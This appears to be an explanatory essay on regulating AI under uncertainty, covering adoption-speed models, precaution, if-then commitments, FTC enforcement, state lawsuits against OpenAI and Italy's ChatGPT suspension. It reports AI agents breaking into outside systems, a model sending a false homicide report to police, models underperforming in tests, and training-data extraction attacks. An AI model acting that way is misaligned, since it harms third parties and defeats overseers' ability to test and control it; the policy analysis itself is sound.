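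A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the current yearly chance of a disaster, multiplied by the chance of being unable to switch back and by the present value of the output and damage at stake. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first. In one example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

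In this model, a more powerful technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage, and because when output is growing fast, a short delay sacrifices little output compared with all the gains still to come. In sectors where the damage would be small relative to the new technology's output, a more powerful technology should instead spread faster.

Companies bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so without regulation they would adopt generative AI too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use at a different rate in each sector. If officials lack the information to set those rates, they could let sectors where the potential damage is low adopt it freely and make the others wait until a set date.

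The 40- and 60-year periods should not guide an actual timetable. The starting probability of 20% is simply twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the right values. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) disputes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He calls it "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only when people use a system. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so no harms are discovered if nobody uses the technology.

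In the example above, if the regulator learned nothing from the model's use, immediate release would be worthwhile only when the chance of danger was below about 13%. If use reveals the danger after one period and the regulator can then stop the harm at a loss of 75, the limit rises to about 24%. A regulator that puts the chance at 20% should therefore accept an expected loss in the first period to learn whether the model is dangerous.

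Gans compares the best first-period adoption rate with the best rate if no learning were possible. Here, a regulator is optimistic if it expects the benefits to exceed the harms based on what it knows now.

| How people learn about harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimistic regulator, faster for a pessimistic one |
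| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimistic regulator, no change for a pessimistic one |

A pessimistic regulator might allow some irreversible use of a technology because it would otherwise never find out that the technology was safe. If the regulator is pessimistic enough, it should still refuse.

This reasoning suits harms that appear soon and grow with use. Researchers can test a chatbot's answers in a laboratory, but they can't observe there how a school's pupils and teachers will change their habits once everyone has one. The reasoning is weaker for harms that stay hidden until it is too late to stop them, or that are catastrophic the first time they occur. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity.

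In practice people learn in both ways. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two in a model where a company knows at least as much as the regulator but doesn't bear all the harm, or gains more than its share of the benefits. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator raises as reassuring evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. A company that goes more slowly than the cap allows does so because it sees some value in caution, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this never leaves the public worse off. The cap therefore gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however it learns. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

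Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof depends on conditions that might not hold in practice. The regulator must be able to measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap. The company must agree with the public about which outcomes are good and bad, even though it cares too little about the harm. The regulator also still needs its own estimate of the danger to set the cap.

Option value can also be a reason to postpone a rule. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, points out that regulators can act now or wait for new information and keep the authority to act later. A hasty law may be hard to undo once companies and agencies have built their work around it. Until 2023, US government guidance on regulation told agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay has costs. Sunstein observes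 that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes those costs hard to calculate.

Regulators can decide partly by asking which choice would be harder to reverse. A legislature can repeal a testing requirement, but it cannot take back published model weights. A government that waits also needs the staff and legal powers to act later. *Radical Optionality* proposes avoiding overregulation for now while building up the government's ability to regulate. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, treat a rule as an investment that officials can delay, expand, revise or abandon. This works only if someone monitors the rule's effects and officials are willing to reopen their own decisions.

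### The precautionary principle and maximin

Under the precautionary principle, officials may act against a serious or irreversible threat before they have full proof of it. Most versions of the principle do not specify how much precaution to take. Under maximin, a more exact rule, officials choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

In the two-period example, the worst outcome of releasing the model now is 20 − 150 = −130. The worst outcome of waiting for a perfect test is 0, because the regulator would then keep a dangerous model off the market. Maximin therefore favours waiting, and would do so even if the chance of danger were one in a million, when immediate release would be worth almost 20 and waiting about 10. An official who knows the probabilities would be foolish to ignore them, so the case for maximin depends on not knowing them.

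Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, B seems the sensible choice. Gardiner relies on three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: the person choosing cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option provides, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the other options. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise any imaginable disaster would justify a precaution.

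Tokson considers AI a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin, because its development is uncertain and many experts consider a catastrophe possible. Loss of control seems to meet the conditions on unknown probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. The condition on gains is harder to meet, because few people are indifferent to the new medicines or higher incomes that AI might bring.

Sunstein's main objection is that regulation can have terrible worst cases too. A ban on advanced models might delay a treatment for a deadly disease, or leave the most powerful systems to a government that takes fewer precautions. If the worst outcome of waiting in the example were −200, because the model would have helped to stop a pandemic, maximin would favour immediate release. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that a regulator who tries to take precautions against every risk can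 do nothing, since even inaction is risky. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) says the rule is generally "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, though he allows exceptions, including some cases where the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable.

Defenders of precaution can reply that Sunstein's objection is much weaker against modest measures than against bans. If a regulator requires another month of testing, the public gives up one month of benefits, which comes fairly close to meeting Rawls's condition about gains, whereas a ten-year delay does not. Gibson and Tang favour erring on the side of caution because the possible harm is so great, but want officials to keep their rules flexible. Used this way, maximin can help justify modest safeguards against a credible catastrophe, but it gives little guidance when both action and inaction could end in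 disaster.

### Rules that produce evidence

A regulator can also use its first rules to gather some of the evidence it lacks. It can require companies to test models before release and to disclose the test conditions, including how long outside testers had and whether the company paid them. It can make companies report incidents, publish their safety practices and share data on how people use their products. Governments can also protect independent researchers, who often have to bypass a model's safeguards to measure how easily criminals could misuse it. Many companies' terms of service prohibit this. In 2024, some 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for good-faith work of this kind.

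Tests are most useful when they measure what AI adds to existing dangers. Carpenter and colleagues describe an exercise for the research organisation RAND in which teams played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to the viability of their plans. This result was reassuring about models from 2024 or earlier, but it is weak evidence about later ones. Requiring companies to repeat such tests on each new model would keep the evidence current.

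The results matter only if someone acts on them. An if-then commitment, like Xavier's triggers, fixes the response in advance. For example, if a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, its developer must not release it until its safeguards pass a further test. Carpenter and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky's (2024) proposal that developers commit to shutting down models that show dangerous abilities of this kind. People who disagree about whether or when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Those who expect no danger should expect the commitment to place little burden on developers.

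A developer's commitment to act when a set trigger is reached works only if the trigger detects the risk. A model that performs worse in tests than in real use may never reach a trigger based on test scores, and no trigger covers a harm that nobody has imagined. The commitment also does not bind the developer as a law would. A regulator can reduce these problems by using several triggers, based on real incidents as well as test scores, and by having outsiders judge whether a company has reached them.

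Lawmakers can also use a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless they renew it. This makes an ineffective rule less likely to become permanent, but a deadlocked legislature could let a good one lapse. Lawmakers can avoid that by requiring a review instead of setting an end date, though the review may not lead to any change.

Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, argue that regulators should revise AI rules continuously. They take the idea of adaptive governance from environmental management, where officials adjust their measures as they observe the effects. Governments would set binding minimum standards now and improve them as they learned more, with companies, researchers and the public taking part. Reuel and Undheim contrast this with laws that legislators leave unchanged for five or ten years. The European Commission, for example, proposed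 its AI law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators later had to add provisions for general-purpose models.

Reuel and Undheim admit that their approach could lead to weak oversight, legal uncertainty and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who supervise it. Each revision gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules, and companies that cannot predict next year's rules will find it harder to plan. Lawmakers could limit both problems by keeping a law's aims and revision dates fixed while leaving technical details, such as test methods, open to change.

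Demands for more evidence have also long been an excuse for delay. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation, and fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change even though their internal reports anticipated severe harm. Casper and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands for evidence can delay AI policy too. AI companies have much of the relevant evidence, so a government that waits for proof of harm before requiring disclosure may never get that proof. Reporting rules help solve this problem, but a government could then keep collecting reports indefinitely without acting. Setting triggers and deadlines for action makes such delay harder.

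*Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), a Stanford Cyber Policy Center report directed by the legal scholar Florence G'sell, surveys how governments approach AI regulation. It places the United States near the hands-off end of a range, China at the other end, and the European Union in between. G'sell's team recognise the evidence dilemma but conclude that governments cannot wait for complete information, because by then it may be too late to prevent unacceptable risks. They want developers and outsiders to test models rigorously before release, and argue that enforcement may matter more than legislation. Governments would therefore have to hire people who understand AI, since most of the expertise is in private companies.

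Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, doubts that testing and risk management can do what their supporters hope, because these methods assume that officials know roughly what can go wrong. Generative AI and the economies and societies in which people use it are all unpredictable, so some harm is inevitable while everyone learns. Howell prefers separate rules for particular uses, with insurance and other ways of compensating people who are harmed. A hospital regulator, for instance, could set rules for AI that helps with diagnosis without restricting AI that writes advertisements.

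Rules for specific uses of AI draw on the knowledge of existing regulators and burden fewer harmless products. But the Stanford team consider it particularly important to regulate the technology itself, partly because of general-purpose models. If such a model can help with cyberattacks, a hospital regulator and a bank regulator may each assume the problem is someone else's responsibility. Insurance, like liability, cannot make up for mass deaths, and insurers need estimates of probability as much as regulators do. Howell's approach therefore works best for frequent, limited harms. For dangers from a model's general abilities, governments would need at least some rules that apply to the model itself.

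The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk and object to restricting people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. For example, suppliers of biological materials could check their customers more carefully, and software companies could fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI, so a government can justify them without agreement on how dangerous AI is.

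In Gans's model, a regulator needs to learn less before allowing the use of AI if preparations are in place to reduce the damage. But such resilience cannot help after a catastrophe nobody can recover from, and stronger defences take time to build. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that slowing the spread of a technology provides some of that time. A government that relies mainly on resilience may therefore still need to limit how fast companies scale up their most capable systems.

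## The US Federal Trade Commission: from AI fraud to safety incidents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that protects consumers from dishonest and harmful business practices. It cannot license AI models or order tests before their release. Its main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and does not mention AI. The FTC has used Section 5 against AI-related fraud for several years. In 2026 it began investigating companies whose AI agents had broken into outside systems.

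### The tests for deception and unfairness

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) lists what the FTC must show to prove deception. A company must have made a claim, left something out or engaged in a practice that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning that it matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to find anyone who was actually misled. Ferguson was an FTC commissioner when he wrote this and is now the agency's chairman.

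The test for unfairness concerns injury. *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024), a law journal article, quotes the provision under which the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

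The FTC once had more freedom. In the 1970s it also considered whether a practice violated public policy or was unethical. After a backlash against its ambitious rules, the FTC abandoned most of them and developed a test based on injury, which Congress later wrote into the law.

A voice-cloning scam is both deceptive and unfair under the FTC Act. It is deceptive because the victim reasonably believes a lie about who is calling and sends money. It is also unfair because it causes a loss that bank records show, the victim had no practical way to avoid that loss, and the scam has no benefits.

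Suppose instead that a company releases a model that might one day help a novice make a biological weapon. If the company has not misled anyone about the model's safety, there is no deception. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show that an injury was likely and weigh it against the model's benefits. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, points out that the FTC's policy on unfairness excludes "merely speculative" harms. A 1% yearly chance of catastrophe can justify an expensive rule in a break-even analysis, but the FTC would struggle to persuade a judge that such an event is "likely".

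### How much fraud involves AI

Consumers sent the FTC 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and over $12 billion in 2024. The most common type was the imposter scam, in which someone poses as a trusted party such as a bank or an official. Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* puts losses from these scams at $3.5 billion, nearly three times the 2020 figure.

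The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* cites an FTC estimate that fraud could have cost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, including unreported fraud, or about 16 times the reported amount.

The FTC's headline totals do not separate out scams that used AI. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, used internet crime complaints made to the FBI to estimate that Americans lost $148.2 billion online in 2025. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes this as over seven times the losses reported to the FBI, which puts the reported losses at about $21 billion. The FBI and FTC totals cannot simply be added, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies.

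The federation also estimated AI-enabled fraud for the first time, at $6.3 billion, or about 4% of its total. If it scaled up reported AI losses by the same factor as other losses, victims had reported about $0.9 billion. The true share could be higher, because victims may not realise that a computer produced the voice on the phone. But some scammers who used AI would have succeeded without it, so the losses caused by AI could be smaller than the estimate.

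We also can't learn much about AI from the overall rise in fraud. Total reported losses grew by about 25% in 2025, according to the FTC. But losses to people impersonating government officials, a crime that cloned voices should make easier, grew by only about 6%, from $866 million to about $920 million (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2026).

### False claims, impersonation and deleted models

In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against five companies in a sweep called Operation AI Comply. The law firm Reed Smith notes that three of the five involved deceptive business opportunities, an old type of scheme that now used AI as a selling point. Another company, DoNotPay, had advertised a "robot lawyer". It settled, and consumers received $193,000 in refunds, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. Ferguson supported this case because the company had deceived people about what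 its service could do. The FTC could compare the advertising with the product and did not have to predict anything about AI.

The Impersonation Rule, which took effect in 2024, prohibits people from posing as a business or a government body. It lets the FTC seek refunds for victims and penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. By late October 2026 the agency had completed 14 enforcement actions and obtained more than $80 million for consumers, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026). That is about 2% of what consumers reported losing to imposters in 2025 alone. The rule may also have deterred some scams, which these figures don't measure.

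As adopted, the rule does not cover a caller who imitates someone's daughter, although Section 5 still prohibits the deception. The rule also does not make the supplier of a voice-cloning tool responsible for what a scammer does with it. The FTC had proposed covering suppliers but dropped the idea when commenters warned that it would punish companies that knew nothing about their customers' plans. Ferguson describes a later, narrower proposal that would cover only suppliers who knew or had reason to know that a customer would use their product for impersonation. In September 2026, the FTC asked for comments on whether online platforms should face new rules when their advertising tools help promote such scams.

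The FTC can also require a company to delete a model built with wrongly obtained data. The FTC said Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had misled users about facial recognition. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the facial-recognition models it had developed with their photos. The FTC obtained a similar order in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose weight-loss app had collected children's data without parental consent.

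A company may be willing to pay a fine if it can keep a valuable model, so deletion can be a better deterrent. The FTC also does not need to forecast future harm, because the violation is how the company obtained its data. However, facial-recognition models are much narrower than a general-purpose model trained on a large part of the internet. Deleting a general-purpose model because some of its data was unlawful would also destroy much that the developer had built lawfully, and it would not remove other people's copies if the model was open-weight. European authorities can order less drastic measures, such as Italy's temporary suspension of ChatGPT over personal data. Deletion also does not address capability risk, since a developer can train a dangerous model entirely on lawfully obtained data.

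### Rytr and the punishment of a tool

The most disputed case in the 2024 sweep was against Rytr, which sold a writing assistant with 43 functions, including writing emails, blog posts and story plots. One function wrote customer reviews. A user entered some keywords or a product title, chose a tone and received up to three drafts. Subscribers paying $29 a month could generate unlimited drafts.

The FTC objected that the drafts contained specific details the user had never supplied, so anyone who posted them unchanged would almost certainly be posting a false review. It accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive shoppers, a legal theory under which a supplier can be responsible for a fraud that somebody else carries out. The FTC found 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 reviews and 114 who had each generated more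 than 1,000, but it did not identify any review that had been published.

Rytr had already withdrawn the function, and it agreed not to offer any service for generating reviews. The Commission's outgoing majority approved the order on 16 December 2024, over the objections of Ferguson and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak.

Ferguson traced the means-and-instrumentalities theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The court held the manufacturer responsible for misleading customers, even though the shops that sold the clothing knew the truth. The FTC later used the theory mainly against products that were deceptive in themselves or had no honest use, and against companies that supplied false marketing material for others to repeat. Ferguson argued that Rytr's tool was different because an honest customer could use it to draft an honest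 review. He wrote that, by the majority's reasoning, the makers of pencils and printers would also be breaking the law. For a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, he thought the FTC should have to show that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that a particular customer would use it to deceive people.

Holyoak applied the unfairness test and found no proof of injury. She also criticised the majority for ignoring the benefits of a tool that saves time and can suggest ideas. For example, a draft review of a dog shampoo might mention shedding and remind the owner that the dog had been shedding more. She was also concerned about the effect on other companies, which read FTC settlements as a guide to what the agency will punish, even though a court might have rejected the agency's reasoning.

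It is hard to think of an honest reason to generate 10,000 product reviews, but the FTC could have investigated what the heaviest users did with the reviews before it acted. If those users had posted fake reviews, the FTC would have had victims and a much stronger case. It could also have sought a narrower order, such as a limit on the number of reviews per user, which would have left honest customers with a useful tool.

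Ferguson also argued more broadly for restraint, writing that neither AI's critics nor its supporters really understood its potential, and that this ignorance was "a reason to stay our hand". This is a reasonable use of option value for fake reviews. Websites can delete them and the FTC can prosecute the people who post them, so the FTC loses little by waiting for better evidence. The argument is much weaker for irreversible harms.

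In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan instructed the FTC to review earlier orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. The agency, by then chaired by Ferguson, set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025 with Rytr's consent. The law blog Inside Privacy called this the FTC's first action under the plan. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* adopts most of the dissenters' reasoning. It concludes that the original complaint did not establish either violation, so the ban could not benefit anyone.

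The FTC also wrote to companies about a separate rule that prohibits fake reviews. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) saw this as a shift from policing technology to policing its use. The reversal shows that officials can undo a premature order within about a year, and that an AI company cannot rely much on a settlement when control of the agency changes.

### The investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic

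When asked on 25 September 2026 about AI agents that had gained access to outside systems, Ferguson refused to describe agents as actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own", according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He said reviews of their audit trails, the records of what agents were told and did, showed they had carried out instructions. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026) quotes him comparing an agent to a hammer and saying that the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

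This is compatible with his position on Rytr, because Rytr's customers would have committed any fraud, whereas the AI companies were running the agents themselves. A harder case is when a customer's agent does something that neither the customer nor the developer wanted. By the reasoning in Ferguson's dissent, the developer would probably not be liable unless it had reason to expect the harm.

His point about audit trails also leaves a gap, because an instruction to complete a test is not an instruction to break into another company's computers. This difference matters in criminal law. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who warned that the main US hacking statute applies only if a person accesses a system intentionally. The unfairness test under Section 5 does not require intent, but the FTC would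 still have to prove substantial injury to consumers. That may be difficult if an agent entered a company's system without taking money or personal data.

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation both companies had used to analyse incidents. The inquiry had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to an unnamed source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

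The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case. If a company advertised safeguards it knew were unreliable, the agency could act without proving that anyone was injured.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the demand became public on the day the company applied to list its shares. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. By 4 November the FTC had not taken legal action against either company or given a date for the testimony.

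### The lawsuits by eight states

State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer protection laws and can sue without the FTC's permission. On 14 October, the day of the FTC's demands, eight of them sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, even though the Republican president opposes slowing AI development. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said the states would not "hold our breath" for a federal law.

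Eight US states have sued OpenAI, accusing it of making ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it. They say the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, helped people plan violence and coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves. According to the Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, the main legal claims are that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and that it created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users are better than those of many competitors and that no system can be perfect.

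These are near-term harms, and the states can try to prove them with chat records, medical evidence and OpenAI's own advertising. But the lawsuits also address long-term risk. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they cover both harm to children and agents that hack. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*, Arkansas wants to restrict advanced testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards. The Free Press Journal reports a similar demand from the states in general, that OpenAI not develop self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values.

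Evidence that a chatbot harmed a teenager may show that OpenAI was careless, but it does not establish how dangerous a self-improving model would be. A judge who granted the request would also have to decide what counts as proof of alignment, for which researchers have no accepted test. The states would in effect be asking a court to create a licensing system, though the court lacks the technical staff a regulator would need to run one.

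### Whether existing law is enough

Ferguson wants the United States to use its existing laws before it considers new ones. He also warned against listening only to the leading AI companies about how to regulate them. Those companies have continued to ask for new rules. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies called for tighter controls on advanced AI.

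Section 5 has several advantages. Lawmakers do not have to define a frontier model or choose a compute threshold that may soon be outdated. The law applies to chatbots, agents and products not yet invented. It can also apply to foreign companies, because the U.S. Code (2018) covers practices in foreign commerce that are likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury within the United States. The FTC can demand internal documents that outsiders would otherwise never see.

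The main objection is that the FTC usually acts after harm has occurred, which would be too late in a catastrophe. The law does permit earlier action when injury is likely, or when a company makes misleading claims about safety. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the FTC can enforce the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in September 2026. But this kind of enforcement only holds companies to what they promised, so it may encourage vague commitments. It also gives the FTC no way to require a safety test that a company never promised to run.

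The FTC could still gather evidence earlier by using Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to supply information for a study. On 28 October 2026, it ordered nine companies to explain within 45 days how they use personal data to set prices and pay, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. A similar study of AI developers could cover their internal tests, near misses and controls on agents. It would cost far less than a licensing system and would help Congress decide whether one is needed.

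Another objection is that the FTC may discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Much of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents came from the companies. If a frank report leads to a 50-page subpoena and questions for executives, lawyers at other companies will probably advise them to write less. Ferguson's emphasis on what a supplier knew could make this worse, because a company that looks hard for dangerous uses of its model creates evidence against itself. Including METR could also make independent researchers more reluctant to examine incidents.

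The FTC can reduce this incentive by making it worse for a company to hide an incident than to disclose it. Ferguson has suggested that the FTC's powers against companies that hide data breaches could also apply to AI developers, and the Super Intelligence Force, a government group that he co-chairs, has ordered companies to report incidents immediately. But companies that are required to report may still not be candid. The FTC could encourage them to be candid by reducing penalties for those that report promptly and fix the problem, while still making them compensate anyone they harmed.

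There is little evidence so far that the investigation has silenced anyone. In October, after the FTC had confirmed the investigation, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police. But the model had sent the report back in July.

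## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT over personal data

European data-protection authorities can order a company to stop using people's data while they investigate it. Italy's authority, the Garante Privacy, used this power against OpenAI in March 2023, and people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, but in 2026 a court annulled the fine without examining whether the company had broken the law.

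### The leak and the emergency order

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly paying subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source software library and fixed it the same day. The leak might have affected 440 people in Italy, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which imposed the fine.

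The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Its grounds went well beyond the leak:

- OpenAI had not properly informed users, or other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with the data.
- It had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models. The GDPR requires one, such as a person's consent, a contract with them or a "legitimate interest" that their rights do not outweigh.
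- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it intended the service for people over 13.

Officials could check most of this by reading OpenAI's privacy policy and opening an account.

The Garante's president issued the order alone under an urgency procedure. Il Foglio (2023) explained that the order would lapse unless the authority's four-member board confirmed it within a month, which the board did on 8 April. The order restricted the use of data and did not mention blocking a website, but OpenAI responded by cutting off access from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

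### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and its managers did so by video two days later. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists in full. ChatGPT could return once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. The table combines some of the conditions.

| What the Garante required | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
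|---|---|---|
| Explain the training to users and non-users, and show users the notice before they sign up | 30 April | Published new privacy information and linked to it from the sign-up page |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | 30 April | Added online forms, including an opt-out for users' chats |
| Correct false personal information, or erase it if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests, but was still researching how to correct a model |
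| Stop relying on a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| Ask users their age | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age |
| Verify users' ages | Plan by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company |
| Run an information campaign with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Gave an interview and bought newspaper notices without agreeing them first |

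OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT became available again that day. Some of the changes were weak. A child can type in a false date of birth, and Yoti's method of estimating age from a selfie had an average error of 1.79 years, enough to mistake many 12-year-olds for 13-year-olds. OpenAI also never fully solved the problem of correcting errors. It later told the Garante that it corrected them where it could and otherwise kept the information out of ChatGPT's answers.

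### The fine and the appeal

The Garante adopted the €15 million fine on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It charged €9 million for failures over transparency, age checks and the legal basis for training, and €5.68 million for the inadequate information campaign. Only €320,000, about 2% of the total, was for failing to notify the Garante of the leak that had started the case. The Garante also ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

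OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer service. Its lawyers began documenting a legal basis in January 2023, about six weeks after the release. The Garante replied that a company must comply with the GDPR before it processes people's data, however popular its product turns out to be. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy by March 2023, and the training data could have included information about almost anyone in the country.

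The appeal depended on which country's authority had the right to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where that establishment is based. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's authority recognised it as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante sent OpenAI formal charges. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it sent Ireland only those that were continuing, including the false information about people.

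The judge rejected this distinction and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that a case must move to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already reached a final decision. Otherwise, the judge reasoned, a court would have to examine the violations before it could establish who was allowed to investigate them. She did not consider OpenAI's other nine objections. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls this a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits.

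PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* takes the case as a sign that companies can exploit the system. OpenAI's conduct is weak evidence for that, because it founded the subsidiary six days before the emergency order and says it was planning this before the leak. Still, another company could open an office in a country of its choice during an investigation. The Garante could have avoided the problem by deciding sooner. It issued the fine 19 months after the emergency order, and a final decision within the first ten months would have come before Ireland took over.

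The judgment did not overturn the 2023 emergency order. The judge also noted that the GDPR lets a national authority adopt provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even if another country's authority is leading the case. A regulator can therefore still move quickly, but for most companies with an EU base it must leave the final penalty to the lead authority.

### Why personal data is hard to remove from a model

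A company can delete a customer's record from a database but not from a trained model, because training spreads what the model learns over billions of weights, and no single weight holds a person's address. The model can still reproduce some passages from its training data word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Deleting the original document doesn't change the weights. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the document, which is far too expensive to do for every request. Researchers are working on cheaper ways to make a model "unlearn" material, but it is difficult to prove that the information has gone.

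In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered 604 passages of training data that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had memorised. Of these, 32 contained contact details such as a phone number or email address. Some of the 604 passages appeared in only one training document. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT, some with personal details, for about $200.

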